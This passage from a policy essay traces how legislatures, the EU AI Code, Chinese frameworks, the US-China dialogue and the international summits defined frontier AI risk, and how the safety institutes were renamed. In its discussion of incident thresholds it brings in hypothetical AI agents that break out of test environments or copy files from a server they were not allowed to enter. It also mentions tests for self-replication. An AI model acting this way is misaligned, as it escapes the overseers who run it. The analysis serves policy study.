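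Even within SB 53, "critical safety incident" has two definitions. The one for whistleblower protection includes a theft of model weights that damages only property, but the one for reporting does not. An employee who handles such thefts could therefore be protected as a whistleblower even where the company has no duty to report them.

### Where the European list came from

Much of the European list goes back to the commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Recital 110 of the AI Act (part of the explanatory text before the articles) describes dangers that "international approaches" had already identified. It begins with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which comes from the Bletchley Declaration. It then covers weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, models that copy themselves, and bias, in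 the same order as the White House commitments. Both texts divide cyberattacks into "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use".

A voluntary list of things to test reached a European statute in less than a year. It probably came through the G7's code of October 2023, which has nearly the same list. Samwald and colleagues cite recital 110 of the statute as a basis for their four risks, and their description of cyber offence repeats its phrases "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use".

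The list became shorter during the drafting of the Code. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked for comments on the first draft's "Taxonomy of systemic risks", which had six entries, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. In the final text, automated research is a possible source of loss of control, and discrimination is one of the examples for companies to consider. These changes brought the named risks closer to the Frontier Model Forum's three domains, although the drafters kept manipulation as a fourth.

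The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk and replaced performance indicators with sharper reporting duties. The final chapter has ten commitments. The totals do not show whether the shorter list is weaker or only better organised.

Some of the drafters had worked on earlier texts. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was vice-chair of another. The Code's definition of loss of control resembles one published in 2026 by the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs.

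### How California settled on its definition

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The report called for transparency and whistleblower protection, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

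*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The statute also cites the report as evidence that AI could pose catastrophic risks. But SB 53 applies only to the largest models, as SB 1047 would have. The legislature acknowledged Newsom's objection by noting that smaller models might later need their own law.

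SB 53 covers a model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Both the number and the phrase can be traced to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested the number three months before the order, but in different wording.

The legislature's list of dangers probably draws partly on the International AI Safety Report. The list refers to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the report's three categories. It leaves out the third, systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs.

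The number of victims required fell while the bill was before the legislature. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives it as more than 100, while the final law uses 50 and so covers smaller disasters. Another change narrowed the definition. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the bill had counted damage from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text mentions only a single incident, so ten linked attacks that each did $200 million of damage might no longer count as a catastrophe.

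The committee's September analysis lists further amendments that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They:

- removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some types of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm
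- excluded information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and losses of share value
- replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks"

Before the amendment on incidents, a developer might have had to report a loss of control that hurt nobody. The analysis shows that opposition from outside the legislature affected the definitions as well as the penalties, but not who asked for which change, so we can't attribute any particular phrase to a company.

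### How New York and Illinois came to use the same words

New York's legislature passed its version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required a "safety and security protocol" against "critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

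MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it. Under a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, New York adopted most of California's text but kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The final law does not require independent audits or protect whistleblowers. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

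New York's lawmakers clearly copied California's, even in the opening declarations. California's legislature says that the state leads the world in AI "through companies large and small and through the state's remarkable public and private universities", and New York's says the same about New York. But New York's lawmakers left out California's reference to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

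Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as "modeled after" the California and New York laws. An alternative bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, used the term "critical harm" and set the number of victims at 100 or more. But SB 315 also made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

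California settled on the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the other two states copied its text, so their agreement is weak evidence that these are the right numbers. None of the laws includes a reason for treating 51 serious injuries as catastrophic but not 50. Any other shared threshold would also give legislatures the cutoff they need and save companies from having to follow three different rules.

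### Which companies supported the texts

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the European Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

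In California, Anthropic supported SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law. The September committee analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 (California Legislature, 2025).

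OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's law when Hochul signed it, and both asked for federal rules. Tech Jacks Solutions lists the two companies as supporters of the Illinois bill and TechNet as an opponent, but it had not confirmed these positions from official statements.

A law that requires every company to publish a framework is less of a burden on one that already does. Anthropic had published its own for two years when California enacted SB 53. Its support for the law could reflect concern about safety, an interest in holding its competitors to the same standard, or both, and the law's public record is not enough to determine which.

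### Did companies write their own definitions into law?

The best evidence that developers and governments came to describe AI risk in the same terms concerns thresholds. California's legislature says in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and the law requires large developers to have one. New York's lawmakers make the same point. All four texts let the developer decide which capabilities are too dangerous, so companies still largely write their own rules on thresholds and consequences, the most demanding level of agreement. California's late amendments also gave opponents of SB 53 much of what they wanted.

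The claim is less convincing for the legal definitions. The 10^26 rule repeats the wording of an executive order, and California lowered the number of victims required, so its definition covers more incidents. Lawmakers also turned promises that companies could quietly abandon into legal duties with penalties, and some of the industry's main trade groups opposed the bill even after winning several concessions. Illinois lawmakers required the audits that California had dropped.

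The European Code fits even less well with the idea that developers got the wording they wanted. Meta refused to sign it, which would be unlikely if the text matched its wishes, and the Code requires OpenAI to assess manipulation even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework. The White House list shows that company promises can shape legislation, but the government wanted those promises too, so the wording does not show which side proposed it.

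Public rules can also influence company policies. Google DeepMind's thresholds for "harmful manipulation", added later in 2025, use the same phrase as the Code. The dates and wording are consistent with borrowing but do not prove it. The influence is explicit in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for developers that draws mainly on the European Code and only secondarily on existing company policies.

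## Chinese frameworks and the US–China dialogue

China joined the Bletchley Declaration, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai joined the Seoul commitments. Chinese authorities, companies and laboratories have since written their own documents on AI risk. These documents are a useful test of how widely the description of the danger is shared, because American developers might sway officials in Washington or London but have little influence over regulators in Beijing.

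### What the Chinese texts cover

China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern the content that models produce. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, providers must register any model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the model must pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into tests for 31 kinds of risk.

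A chatbot that repeated a banned account of Chinese history would probably fail the assessment, though no Western frontier safety framework would treat that as a severe risk. Zhang and colleagues want China to do more about catastrophic risks, and write that its current measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms".

Weapons and loss of control appear mainly in non-binding documents. The most official of these is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published with the national computer emergency response team in September 2024 and updated a year later. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its applications, and those that affect society. These include the spread of weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models. The 2025 version made "prevent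 loss of control" a governance principle and called for more consensus on how to address that risk together.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, with red-teaming and "alignment checks". These are closer to the promises American companies made to the White House in July 2023 than to the Seoul commitments, which include thresholds and conditions for a halt. An updated version from July 2025, which five more companies signed, adds a promise to assess the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the phrase is vague and could refer to something much less serious.

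The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, as a template for developers to adopt. It has two limits for each danger. As a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which closely resembles the concern about novices in Western frameworks.

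The table compares the dangers that Zhang and colleagues report from each text.

| Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Biological, chemical and nuclear | Yes, grouped with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Open-source misuse, harm to society |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments | Perhaps, as "abuse" in "frontier fields" | Security vulnerabilities in general | Perhaps, through "alignment checks" | Other risks, unspecified |
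| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Biological | Yes | Yes | Focus on catastrophic risks |
| National standard of April 2025 | Not among its main areas | Not among its main areas | Not among its main areas | Content, discrimination, fair business, individual rights, reliability |

Comparing these texts with Western ones by their categories of risk is more reliable than matching words, because Chinese has a single everyday word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and translators have to choose between them. In English, TC260's document is a "safety" framework and the incidents in China's emergency plan are "AI security" incidents, but the Chinese texts use the same word.

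### How Western terms reached China

The clearest borrowing is in the tests. The Shanghai framework prescribes two American sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, to find out whether a model is nearing the biological red line. The Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement, helped create WMDP-Bio. A laboratory that uses another group's test also adopts part of that group's idea of what makes a model dangerous.

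In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and rated two of them high risk. The institute was partly concerned with how often people without professional training could get complete attack code. Its report refers to risk frameworks from the European Union, the United Kingdom and major developers, so its researchers knew of Western work when they chose what to measure.

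Zhipu's signature at Seoul is much weaker evidence, because METR had found no framework from the company by December 2025. DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence. It did not publish the results, so its practice is hard to compare with other developers'.

Terms for AI risk have also passed between China and the West through scientists. Bengio helps organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. The Shanghai framework also calls its upper limits "red lines". The dialogues may have influenced that wording, but "red line" is also a stock phrase in Chinese politics.

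In September 2024, the Chinese scholars Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed another statement from the dialogues, asking governments to create institutions for "emergency preparedness". Three months later, TC260 released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build systems for early warning and emergency response.

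The scientists may have helped to get AI added to the list of emergencies that China plans for. But the Chinese state has run its emergency system since the early 2000s, and the law divides the work into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. Officials had already added computer networks to the list and could have added AI without foreign prompting.

Zhang and colleagues use this domestic system to argue for frontier safety frameworks. They suggest that capability thresholds would fit into its first two phases, prevention and early warning. They also describe other jurisdictions as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks. That is probably true of some officials, but it is hard to reconcile with a Chinese framework that relies on American tests. Their paper, published in June 2026, recommends that Chinese regulators make frontier safety frameworks compulsory,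 so the regulators presumably had not done so by then.

Citations are better evidence of contact than of agreement. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng had signed the extinction statement. The contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. The writing group, however, came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference.

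The paper describes the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and takes its figures on cyberattacks from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It also cites an article from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to argue that American export controls may damage the United States' own technological lead.

The World Internet Conference's list of risks includes the security of computing power and "supply chain vulnerabilities", which are major concerns for China because it depends on foreign chips. The Frontier Model Forum's list has no equivalent. American officials see restrictions on chip exports as a way to keep a dangerous technology from a rival, while the World Internet Conference treats them as a threat to international cooperation on safety. The two sides could agree about the risk of biological weapons and still each think the other's remedy makes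 AI more dangerous.

### The dialogue announced in September 2026

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 24 September 2026) reports that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handle the tariff negotiations, led the two sides.

By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both official accounts. They are so similar that they almost certainly come from one negotiated text.

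| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments differed mainly over what to call AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use its term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, but continued to write "AI".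 The governments agreed on the substance of a short text but not on its vocabulary, whereas summit declarations usually have the opposite problem.

Neither account, however, names a single risk. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), an Arabic report on the channel. China stressed that advanced systems should remain under human supervision. Governments can discuss the two risks Bessent mentioned without accusing each other of anything, but a state's use of AI in an attack would be much harder to put on the agenda.

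In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", but warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. On the same trip, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to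 add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated.

The November exchange was scheduled for the 27th, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an outcome. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss the duties developers must meet before they release a system. Discussing these duties would bring the talks closer to thresholds and consequences, which the published texts do not address.

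### What "human control" commits them to

The most concrete claim to come out of Shenzhen was Bessent's statement to CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account has the general line about human control but mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. President Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

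"Human control" can mean two things here. In most texts on loss of control, it means that an AI system doesn't escape the people who run it. It can also mean that an officer makes the decision to attack. An army that lets a drone choose and strike targets by itself has broken the promise that Bessent described, even if the drone follows its instructions perfectly and nobody has lost control of it in the first sense. If the drone waits for an officer's approval before every strike, the army has kept its promise, but there is still a loss of control in the first sense if an AI agent from the same supplier breaks out of a test environment.

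Even the military promise can be read in more than one way. Centrum.cz asks whether an officer could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack. If a single approval were enough, a machine might make hundreds of decisions during the day after a person made one in the morning.

### How much the two sides agree on

There is a reasonable case that the agreement is real. TC260 named weapons and loss of control in its own guidance two years before the Washington summit, in a document meant for Chinese developers rather than foreign diplomats. The Shanghai framework limits what a model may do, and China's emergency planners list AI alongside earthquakes. Officials who only wanted to sound cooperative abroad would have had little reason to do any of this at home. Both countries also have an interest in knowing whether an attack on their networks came from a runaway agent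 or the other government.

The evidence against convergence mostly concerns remedies. China requires developers to pass an assessment before release, but the assessment mainly covers content. A World Internet Conference paper proposes a global system centred on the United Nations, the kind of arrangement Trump rejected in Shenzhen. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

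There is evidence of agreement on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risk categories, though it is stronger for Chinese experts and standards bodies than for the binding rules. There is no evidence that the two governments agree on thresholds. The incident channel may force them to set one, because someone has to decide which incidents warrant a call. The White House has not said which incidents count, and in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

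Experts interviewed by VOA had different expectations about which AI incidents the US and China would have to report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese university's server during a test and copied some files, and the company stopped it within an hour, Washington would have to tell Beijing under Triolo's standard but not under Chan's.

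Triolo adds that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. China already requires incident reporting. In the United States the duty comes from state laws, and the company in the example might not have to report under any of them, since its agent injured nobody and did little damage. Washington could then fail to warn Beijing because it never heard about the incident.

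## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the turn away from "safety"

At Bletchley in 2023, China and the United States both accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Both also endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, seven months before they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Delhi declaration does not mention catastrophic harm or use the words "risk" or "safety". Over the same period, government testing bodies in Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their names but kept testing models for many of the same dangers.

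### Three aims in Seoul

The change began at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Their goal of inclusivity included closing digital divides between and within countries and promoting linguistic and gender diversity. Safety had been the purpose of the earlier Bletchley meeting, which treated innovation as a consideration for regulators.

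The leaders did not rank the three aims. For example, a rule requiring developers to test a model for three months before release would serve safety but slow innovation, and it might delay the model's arrival in poorer countries. The declaration does not help a government decide whether such a delay is worthwhile. The leaders still supported safety institutes and mentioned the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI. But the declaration allowed later hosts to build a summit around innovation or inclusivity and present it as a continuation of the series.

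### Who signed in Paris

France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) has six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
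- sustainability for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

The participants also launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. Stilgoe and others had found similar topics lacking at Bletchley, and their fringe event there covered climate and workers' rights. The signatories promised to address only risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation, and did not mention the dangers of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control raised at Bletchley.

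Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. It only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

The first published list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and Brazil are on it. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, six are missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

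The United States and Britain seem to have had different objections to the statement they refused to sign. The United States warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to criticise Europe's "excessive regulation" and to warn against cooperating with China. Britain complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little for security. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, instead gives the same explanation for both refusals, that the statement would slow innovation and did too little for security.

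The British criticism on security was fair. The signatories twice asked for "secure" AI but never mentioned national security or anyone who might use AI in an attack. The statement imposes no rules, so it is harder to find a passage that would have slowed American innovation. The Trump administration may have disliked the statement's general direction, including its support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

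### Seven themes in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country, and by far the largest. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, which the hosts called *chakras*. Each theme has at least one voluntary product.

| Theme | What the participants noted or recognised |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI |
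| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses that others can copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
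| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook for energy-efficient systems |

In the declaration, the participants explicitly acknowledge only one drawback of AI, its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. In Entman's terms, the main problem is unequal access, and the remedy is to share tools and knowledge. The participants don't assign blame for the unequal access.

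The participants wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. "Security in AI systems" usually means protecting the systems from attackers. A chatbot could be secure in this sense and still teach its users how to make a nerve agent.

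Press reports give different totals for the endorsers because they count different things. The official list has 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. On 24 February, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the 21st. Bangladesh is already on the official list, so adding the other two gives 89 states and two organisations. CEPA's "some 91 countries" is slightly too high.

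The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Iran. The day before its release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The Delhi declaration doesn't mention the United Nations or use the word "governance", which appears five times in the Paris statement. Both omissions would have made the declaration easier for Washington to accept, though the final text doesn't show whether the United States requested them.

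The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper that officials circulated on 10 February, contains an earlier version of the declaration. This draft is too late to show where the wording came from, because it had already been revised, contained neither "risk" nor "safety", and had the same sentence on security as the final text. "Safety" was therefore missing at least nine days before the leaders met, so they did not remove it in last-minute bargaining in New Delhi.

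The working group on this theme, which Brazil and Japan chaired, was called "Safe and Trusted AI", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), but the heading in both the draft and the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The group was supposed to produce the Trusted AI Commons and a "global governance framework for AI", but the declaration includes only the Commons.

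### Counting the words

The table shows how often four words appear in the main declaration from each summit. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude titles and lists of countries. The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Declaration | Length in words | "risk" | "safety" | "security" | "innovation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
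| Bletchley, November 2023 | About 1,135 | 18 (16) | 12 (11) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | About 680 | 4 (6) | 8 (12) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 795 | 1 (1) | 4 (5) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 915 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2) | 4 (4) |

CEPA correctly states that the Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety", but it slightly misquotes the sentence on security. In CEPA's version, the "potential security aspects remain important", whereas the participants wrote only that understanding those aspects remains important.

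The use of "risk" declined before the use of "safety" did. Relative to the length of the text, the leaders in Seoul used "safety" slightly more often than governments had at Bletchley, but three of the eight uses are in titles and three more are in the phrase about the three aims. Two of the four uses of "safety" in Paris refer to the earlier summits. "Security" appears only once in the UK government's published version of the Bletchley text, in "food security".

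"Innovation" became more common in Seoul and has stayed at about the same rate since, so the figures do not suggest that it replaced "safety". The word that spread was "voluntary", which does not appear in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations but appears once in the Paris declaration and ten times in the New Delhi one. "Frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley declaration, twice in the Seoul one and not at all in the later two.

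The New Delhi declaration did not mention harm, threats or misuse either, so the word counts did not miss a discussion of the same idea in other terms. It also left out bias, privacy and human rights, which governments had mentioned at Bletchley. It therefore addressed concerns about discrimination no more than concerns about weapons.

The figures probably exaggerate the drop in Seoul. The leaders' declaration was only one of that summit's texts, and the ministers' statement the next day discussed weapons and the evasion of human oversight in detail. The main texts from Paris and New Delhi included no comparable statement by ministers.

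### New names for the testing bodies

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications. These include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

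Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. However, *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in the trade magazine Computing, describes the institute as giving up work on bias and free speech for cybersecurity and crime, though it accepts that crime and security were already part of the institute's remit. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) also describes a significant change of approach, but says the institute originally aimed to deal with weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

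Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee to explain the change. He said that other parts of his department would deal with bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

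That last assurance matters because "security" suggests an enemy. Suppose an AI agent that manages a city's water supply misreads a sensor and cuts off a district. Nobody attacked the system, so an institute that dealt only with hostile people would have no reason to investigate. Kyle's letter allows for such cases, but the press release hardly does.

The Americans followed in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would run voluntary tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for backdoors, oppose "burdensome"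 foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure "US dominance" of international standards.

Two early readings of the American change contradict each other. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw national priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. Lutnick's statement gives some support to both readings, because the center kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks but also took on the job of defending American companies against foreign rules.

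A year later, the center was still testing frontier models, according to two unnamed sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But it had become less influential and less open. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on some of their newest models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the center.

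Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director and no longer published research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The center stopped publishing a year after its first name change, so that change did not itself end publication. But as long as the results stay secret, outsiders have to trust that the testing continues.

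A third renaming affected the network of institutes. When its ten members launched it in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used "AI safety" more than a dozen times in a mission statement of about a page. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that the science of evaluation has to keep pace with the technology, and uses "safety" only in the old name.

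Here the work and the membership changed very little. The founders had planned to develop common best practices for testing. In 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full ability. They plan to look at AI agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AISI. Singapore's and Canada's institutes still have "safety" in their names.

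| Body | Stated reason for the new name | What happened to the testing |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Focus on serious risks with security implications | Continued, with more on crime and nothing on bias |
| US institute, June 2025 | Innovation, national security and an end to "censorship" | Reportedly continued; publication stopped in June 2026 |
| International network, December 2025 | The science of evaluation must keep pace with AI | Continued, with a first guidance document in 2026 |

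An American consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations was also renamed in 2026, without the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the group nevertheless has task groups on "risks and impacts", bias, and chemical and biological security.

The summits dropped the word "safety" along with the dangers it had referred to. The British and American institutes also dropped the word but kept biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks as concerns, which make up most of the short list in company frameworks. Loss of control is in Kyle's letter but not among Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks".

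### Why "safety" lost ground

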